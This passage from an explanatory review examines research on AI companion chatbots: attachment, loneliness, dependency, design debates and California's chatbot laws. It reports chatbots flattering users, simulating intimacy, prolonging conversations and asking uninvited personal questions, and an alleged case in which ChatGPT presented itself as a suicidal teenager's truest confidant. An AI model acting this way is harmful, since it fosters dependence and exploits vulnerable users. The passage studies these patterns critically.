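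Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of around +0.5. They were lower at +1, where the model may have seemed excessive or false. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about +0.28, not far below the level with the strongest effects.

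The appeal also wore off. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, as ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking models and risen for the distant ones. Feeling understood declined in all groups. Yet sadness when conversations ended, the main measure of attachment, was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models and increased over the month. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

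Kirk and colleagues compare this to a distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had each increased or decreased, and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. They call this a signal of dependency formation, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one. If the conversations are also emotional, they estimate one more for every 11.

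"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Feeling a little sadder when a conversation ends is much milder than being unable to stop. Sorting people by whether their ratings rose or fell also puts some in every category by chance. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so chance cannot easily explain why the pattern was more common with relationship-seeking models.

A month with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness or social ties, and the trial's results rule out average effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warmer models. Those who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who discussed emotions did about as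 well as those who had only one conversation, so the difference seems to come from political conversations helping a little.

The trial also changed what people believed about AI in general. Participants with relationship-seeking models agreed about 5 points more strongly that AI is really conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, though most still thought it was not. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. Participants also misjudged how much their model had adapted to them. Among those whose model had no memory of them, people with a relationship-seeking version rated its adaptation 13 points higher. This is a measured case of the ELIZA effect, and the model's manner produced it rather than better prose.

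### Relief from loneliness

Some experimental evidence supports people who say chatbots help them feel less alone. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each conversation. Ratings averaged 36.6 before and several points lower after. Participants underestimated how much a conversation would help. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but the researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

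A drop in loneliness during a single conversation may not last. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with nearly 300 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, some texted another first-year student they did not know, some talked to a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and others wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

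Lasting harm has been hard to find in trials too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the trial's 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. The trial was small and could have missed modest effects, but its results are a reason not to assume that any repeated use of a chatbot is addiction.

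Studies of people who chose to use companions are less reassuring. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review on the website of a company that sells a wellbeing app, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with others. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether. The 743 who did not return may have fared better or worse than those who did.

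There is better evidence for therapy chatbots than for companion chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, notes that randomised trials are more common for chatbots that deliver a specific treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. These trials report promising but varied reductions in symptoms, though many of the trials covered by a 2020 review were small. Colby lacked this kind of evidence when he proposed automated therapy in 1966. The trials support structured programs with a limited purpose, but they don't show that an open-ended companion will relieve depression.

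### When a companion changes

Attachment is easiest to see when a company changes the product. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Linnea Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users experienced the chatbot as intimate, understanding and always there. They reported intense feelings of loss when a policy or technical change abruptly altered or ended the relationship. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette report on more recent research, describes grief among some users after updates to a companion's personality.

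Users of general-purpose chatbots can mind such changes too. In Phang and colleagues' survey, both power users and others appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, with power users reporting slightly more distress. None of this establishes how common grief is, because people with strong feelings are more likely to report them.

A user may know that Replika feels nothing and still grieve when it changes and they lose a nightly conversation they valued. But Fang and colleagues cite research in which users who depended on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. Seeing it this way would have given them a reason to keep returning that someone who regarded it as a diary would not have.

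### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations concern young people who died. Kirk and colleagues note that several deaths have led to lawsuits against AI companies. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, testified before the US Senate. According to Shi and colleagues' account of the testimony, the chatbot gradually presented itself as his truest confidant and told him that it knew him better than his brother did. If so, ChatGPT itself claimed the kind of understanding that ELIZA's users had attributed to the program on their own.

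The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, and noted that systematic studies were lacking. This finding concerns users in general, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death, which courts have to decide from the conversations and the circumstances. The trials can't settle that either, because they studied adults for a few weeks, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout. Average results near zero are therefore compatible with grave harm to a few vulnerable people.

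### From fluency to dependence

In a common account, fluent language makes people think a chatbot understands them, so they confide in it, and confiding makes them dependent. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) proposes a similar sequence that starts with how users picture the chatbot, moves to disclosure, and ends with psychological effects. The evidence varies a lot from step to step.

Nobody has isolated how fluency affects the understanding people attribute to a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the sense of being understood rose by 10 points while the text stayed about equally coherent, so other causes look more important.

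There is only weak evidence that attributing human qualities to a chatbot leads people to confide in it. Relationship-seeking models made people a little more comfortable about disclosing, but the models' replies also included self-disclosure, so people may have been reciprocating. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people disclosed more in plain text than to a humanlike voice.

There is better evidence that confiding affects what people want afterwards. In both large trials, people assigned to discuss personal matters became more inclined to turn to AI. Good advice might have caused this as easily as the experience of confiding. The same assignment did not increase craving in Fang and colleagues' trial, and neither trial shows that people became unable to stop.

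Some people may also become dependent without thinking that a chatbot understands them. Over the weeks of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants came to feel less understood but sadder when conversations ended. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who trusted ChatGPT more were more dependent, but those who thought it recognised and cared about their negative emotions socialised more with other people. Both of Fang and colleagues' results are correlations, so they could reflect existing differences between the people who gave these answers and those who didn't.

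In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues had people seek advice every other day for three weeks from an AI that was flattering, neutral or challenging, and compared them with a group that used no AI. Flattery made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. This is another reason a user could come to prefer a chatbot, even without attributing any more understanding to it.

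Loneliness could produce much of the chain by itself if it separately leads people to see a mind in a chatbot, confide in it and depend on it. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end far better than anything about the chatbot did. Random assignment removes this problem for the effects of topic and manner, but not for the effects of heavy use, trust or seeing ChatGPT as a friend, because participants brought these to the trials or developed them on their own.

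The most recent large trial suggests that chatbots can also increase loneliness even when users don't confide in them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Browser software blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

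Participants who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people had used AI, which fits poorly with the idea that heavy use is the main danger. But it was larger among those who had been using ChatGPT for longer. General mood did not change.

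Participants knew which group they were in, and may have made an effort to see friends because they thought the researchers hoped they would. More of the one-day group also dropped out. Still, the participants' explanations are plausible. Some had gone back to asking relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas, which gives people a reason to talk without requiring intimacy.

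## 2023–2026: what designers owe users

Chatbot companies decide whether a program calls itself "I", how warmly it replies, whether it asks personal questions and how long to keep the answers. Some critics object to any machine that acts as if it cares. Others accept humanlike conversation but want rules against manipulation and the misuse of what people disclose. A third view is that adults who know they are talking to a program should be free to choose.

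### Whether a program should say "I"

Turkle takes the first view. Cooperman quotes her explanation of the title *Artificial Intimacy*: "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she told Laine Perfas (2026) that there is no "I" there, but that people are biologically wired to respond to the word. She said someone can have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but it "doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself" afterward.

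"Deception" is too strong a word where users know they are talking to a program. DOCTOR also said "I", and Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program. But Turkle thinks people lose something when they accept a performance of care in place of real care, even if they aren't fooled. Evidence that users feel better would not answer her objection, just as it would not answer Weizenbaum's objection to automated therapy.

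Cooperman also quotes Turkle's claim that chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm", for instance by overlooking paranoia. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which training LLMs to be warmer made them more flattering and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. This finding supports Turkle on the quality of chatbots' answers, but it does not measure harm to users.

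Turkle also argues that governments cut funding for therapy and social work, and that technology companies then offer chatbots as the remedy for the shortage. She would therefore compare a chatbot with the services a society could pay for, but a person who cannot find a therapist this month has to compare it with no help at all.

Others have proposed that chatbots stop referring to themselves as "I". Munger (2023) called for a ban on the practice in *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*, six months after ChatGPT's release. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested alternative wording in a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill, quoted by FlowingData. Where ChatGPT had apologised that "I" could not help with a request, he would have it say that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to requests of that kind.

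Shneiderman wanted to "clarify responsibility", which is useful even to someone who never mistakes a chatbot for a person. When a chatbot says "I won't", the wording hides the fact that a company made a rule. But rewording the sentence to say that the company designed the chatbot to act this way would be misleading for behaviour that nobody chose. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to invent quotations from Amanda Guinzburg's essays, for example.

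Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on how its models behave, has defended "I" as simply the way anything that speaks refers to itself. She also sees a risk in making Claude more like a tool, because tools have no judgement or ethics and might not push back on a dangerous request. This is a good argument for giving a chatbot judgement, but it doesn't settle the choice of pronoun, because a chatbot can refuse a request without saying "I", as Shneiderman's sentence shows.

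The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* prints a ChatGPT-generated defence in which "I" is a "grammatical convenience". On this account, "I don't know" means the system cannot reliably answer from the available information. Statements about what the program can do can be translated this way, but it is much harder to translate "I am so sorry you are going through this", the kind of sentence Turkle objects to.

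Removing the pronoun might also change less than either side expects. The tutoring program in Nass's politeness experiment called itself "this computer", and students still seemed to be polite to it, although the later replication did not find this effect.

### What a colder chatbot would cost

The argument for humanlike conversation is that it helps people. Besides the week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports an experiment in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard by the chatbot best explained the benefit. Disclosure and distraction alone did not account for it, so a chatbot that only let people type out their troubles might help them less. These effects were immediate, and longer trials have found little lasting relief.

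*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) proposes a compromise called "respectful empathy". The chatbot would still offer support, but be honest that it is not human and avoid language that suggests genuine human care. For example, it might point out a user's progress without claiming to be moved by it. The proposal is sensible, but it is based on teenagers' accounts of overreliance, which cannot show whether such a chatbot would comfort users as well as existing ones do, or leave them less attached.

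Companies have a financial reason to want users to be more attached. "Dependence is problematic," the University of Michigan professor Lionel Robert said in an interview quoted in Hindi's *Robert* (2025). "On the other hand, it's good for business." The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) describes attachment as the core design goal of companion apps. Philosophy News' *The precautionary approach to AI* would therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to explain why a humanlike feature is beneficial and does not create undue risks. In *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen regards replacing human relationships with AI companions as a high-risk use, especially for the young.

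However, an adult may still want a companion while knowing that it is artificial and that its maker profits from attachment. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that people attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. Many had turned to AI when the support around them seemed insufficient. Overruling them because of average effects that are mostly small would take away something they value.

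This argument depends on how well informed people are. A user can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing who keeps the conversation or whether the replies steer them towards staying longer. Respect for adults' choices is therefore a reason to impose strict duties on data and manipulation.

### Labels and reminders

A notice that users are talking to a machine corrects one mistake, the belief that a person is typing. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests showed that LLMs can now easily cause this mistake. Honesty is enough to justify the notice. Earlier experiments suggest that such notices also reduce both closeness and the fear of disclosing, so they could make people less attached and more open.

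A label does little to correct overestimates of what a program understands. The Uehiro Oxford Institute asks whether the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from anthropomorphism. It suggests developers could borrow techniques for countering misinformation, but concedes that even these may not override such a deep tendency.

Some laws require chatbots to repeat the label during a conversation. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such rules in an opinion paper of February 2026. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasons:

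- People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human, and become strongly attached anyway.
- People confide in a chatbot because they expect that a non-human will not judge or tease them. A reminder could therefore encourage them to confide, and confiding makes people feel closer.
- Someone who feels isolated may feel lonelier on hearing that their one source of support is not a person.

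Their most serious worry is that a reminder could lead someone to consider dying in order to join the chatbot in its world. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. WUWM (2026) also reports their point that intimate disclosures to a chatbot lack the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

The first two reasons are in tension. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. Both could be true if people know this but rarely think of it until reminded. This would fit Epley's theory, in which knowledge about machines matters only when people use it. But by that theory, a reminder should also make the chatbot seem less like it has a mind, which is what lawmakers want.

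A defender of reminders could also reply that users' beliefs change. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking model made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious, and a notice on the first day cannot address that change. A later notice would have to mention consciousness explicitly, though, because users can accept that a chatbot is not human and still believe it is conscious. A reminder to take a break might help without changing anyone's beliefs.

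There is too little evidence to say whether reminding users that a chatbot is not human harms or helps them. The argument that it harms them relies on studies of attachment and disclosure in general and on one terrible message, while the argument that it helps relies on intuition. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are probably less risky in less emotional conversations, and according to MSUToday (2026) they want researchers to study how reminders affect dependence and how best to phrase them. A company could test the effects by randomly assigning users to reminders at fixed intervals, reminders that pause when someone is distressed, or no reminders.

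A bill introduced in California in April 2026 would have gone in the opposite direction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) explains that the bill concerned pauses that interrupt a companion chatbot during a crisis. The rationale was that a flattering chatbot can trap a vulnerable user in a loop that reinforces harmful beliefs. A pause would break the loop, but it would also remove the person's support at the worst moment, so its effect would depend heavily on whether it put them in touch with somebody.

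### Less humanlike replies

A company can also train a model to present itself less like a person. The *INTIMA* benchmark (2025) tests for this by classifying a chatbot's replies to emotional messages. Some replies encourage companionship, for instance by claiming human qualities, presenting the chatbot as better than human company, or trying to prolong the conversation. Others keep a boundary by suggesting that the user talk to a person, admitting that a chatbot cannot replace a professional, or resisting the user's attempts to treat it as human.

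Developers can use the benchmark to check how often a model does each of these, but it is based on the assumption that boundaries are good for users. The best evidence for this is Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which more distant models produced less attachment without making people detectably lonelier or more depressed. Of the proposed duties, setting boundaries has the strongest experimental support for reducing attachment.

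It would probably do less for privacy, since the distant models made people only slightly less comfortable disclosing. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that humanlike features sometimes reduce disclosure to counselling chatbots, so removing them could make some users reveal more.

### Warnings before a sensitive message

A privacy warning is most useful just before someone sends a message, when they can still change it. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, built one into a copy of ChatGPT's interface that ran on GPT-4o. When a user pressed "send", software looked for six kinds of detail: names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. If it found any, a panel opened beside the conversation.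 The user could then:

- replace a detail with a label such as "[Phone number]";
- make it vaguer, for instance by keeping only the year of a birth date;
- swap it for a false one;
- turn off the chatbot's memory or opt out of model training;
- ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

Ten computer science students used the chatbot in two sessions, one to four days apart, for tasks such as drafting emails and searching contracts. The researchers supplied the documents, planted personal details in them and asked the students to treat the details as real. They told the students only afterward that the study was about privacy.

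*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that without the panel, the students concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. With the panel, they became more aware of sensitive details and did more to protect them, sometimes by editing a message themselves. Putting the opt-out from training in plain view also made students more likely to notice and use it.

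The panel always came in the second session, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose could explain part of the change. The participants were ten computer science students, who don't represent the public well, and they were protecting strangers' information in a document while a researcher recorded their screens. The result is still plausible, because a warning can alert someone who pastes in a contract without noticing the social security number on page four.

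The panel can miss confessions. The researchers deliberately left health and financial details out of its search, to see whether students would protect those without help. The panel would not open for a message such as "I've started drinking again and my husband doesn't know", which contains none of the six kinds of detail. Another tool, Casper, also warns about sensitive topics and would be more likely to catch it. But the writer already knows the message is sensitive, so a useful warning would have to say who might read it later. That warning might also deter someone who badly needs to tell somebody.

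Timing matters over longer periods too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional matters were more comfortable disclosing than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. A privacy notice that users see only when they open an account comes before most of that change.

Detection also has to happen on the user's own computer. The software in this study ran in the user's browser, so nothing left the computer until the user chose to send it. If a company scanned messages on its own servers, it would already have the disclosure by the time it warned the user.

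### Collecting less and steering less

Collecting and keeping less data protects people whether or not they read a warning. A company cannot leak a conversation it no longer has, or hand it to a court. Users get the same protection whether they confide because they feel understood or because they don't feel judged. But this depends on companies deleting what they promise to delete, and a court can order them to stop deleting it, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

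Limits on manipulation are harder to write because the line between help and steering is unclear. "Dark patterns" are website designs that mislead or pressure people, such as a hidden button for cancelling a subscription. Shi, Xiao and colleagues apply the term to chatbot replies that steer users towards beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not a developer intended this. They identify 11 types from earlier research and 482 reported incidents. These include excessive flattery, simulated intimacy, padding that prolongs a conversation, and uninvited personal questions.

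The researchers then interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, all regular users of LLMs. Each person read 11 scenarios, each with two replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants readily noticed sexual role play, false claims of authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness, or regarded them as normal for a chatbot. Most resisted the patterns they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or preferred some of them as comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants disagreed about who was responsible, naming companies, the model, users or some mixture.

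People in real conversations probably notice less than this, because they have no neutral reply to compare and are busy with a problem of their own. The researchers' finding about flattery agrees with work they cite on websites, where subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. Users therefore cannot be the main defence against tactics that work by being pleasant. But the interviews cannot show how much any of these tactics changes behaviour, and the people who preferred them might object to losing them.

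Uninvited personal questions deserve more attention than they usually get. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, whether a chatbot asked for personal information had the largest effect on how much people revealed. A rule that chatbots should ask only for what they need to answer the user would limit such requests. It would still allow useful questions, such as which other medicines someone takes, and would not require chatbots to sound colder.

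Time limits have weaker support, because in Zhao and colleagues' trial the benefit of giving up AI did not depend on daily minutes of use. Limits may still protect children's sleep or homework, which is a reasonable aim.

### What the law requires

California has the most detailed rules on companion chatbots, in two laws. One, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, became law in October 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's use that year. In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether".

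He promised to work on a replacement, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The state Senate had passed it 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

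| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to adults | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | Keeps this rule |
| Notice to minors | That it is AI, with a reminder at least every three hours | That it is AI, repeated periodically in long sessions |
| Time limits for minors | None, but the reminder suggests a break | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
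| Memory of minors' past chats | No rule | Off by default |
| Minors' personal data | No limits on use | No sale, no advertisements targeted with personal information from chats, and use only for listed purposes |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the company knows are minors | Users whose age checks show they are under 18, or else everyone |

Both laws also require a plan for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. Under Adam's Law, only a parent can change the default settings. It also requires independent audits, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

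An adult who uses an openly artificial companion may receive no notice under either law, which is close to the view that informed adults should choose for themselves. The EU's AI Act similarly does not require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI when this is obvious. New York's Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Act goes further and is one of the laws that require the regular reminders Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise. A Fudan University report (2026) examines it alongside SB 243.

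Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling children that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. The chatbot must not claim to understand a child because of a special relationship between them, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or use excessive praise. The rule about special understanding matches the allegation that ChatGPT told Raine it knew him better than his brother did. Few laws address anything so close to the ELIZA effect, but this rule covers only what the chatbot claims, and a child can come to feel understood without any such claim.

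The law does not ban chatbots from saying "I", and it does not make clear whether "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", a line ELIZA printed in 1966, counts as a claim to have emotions. Its list of forbidden behaviour also omits asking uninvited personal questions, although the law limits what a company may do with a child's answers.

Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text gives companies a choice. If the threat is credible and imminent, a company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It can choose to notify the parent only if doing so would not put the child at risk of serious harm. This choice matters to a teenager who confides in a chatbot because of something at home.

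Safety and privacy conflict elsewhere in the law too. A company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after it notifies a parent of such a threat, or learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of conversations with the chatbot. Families may need these records as evidence, but they are also the most sensitive things a child is likely to type, and the child cannot have them deleted during that period.

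Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion to take effect. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old reminders appear to lapse six months before the new notices begin.
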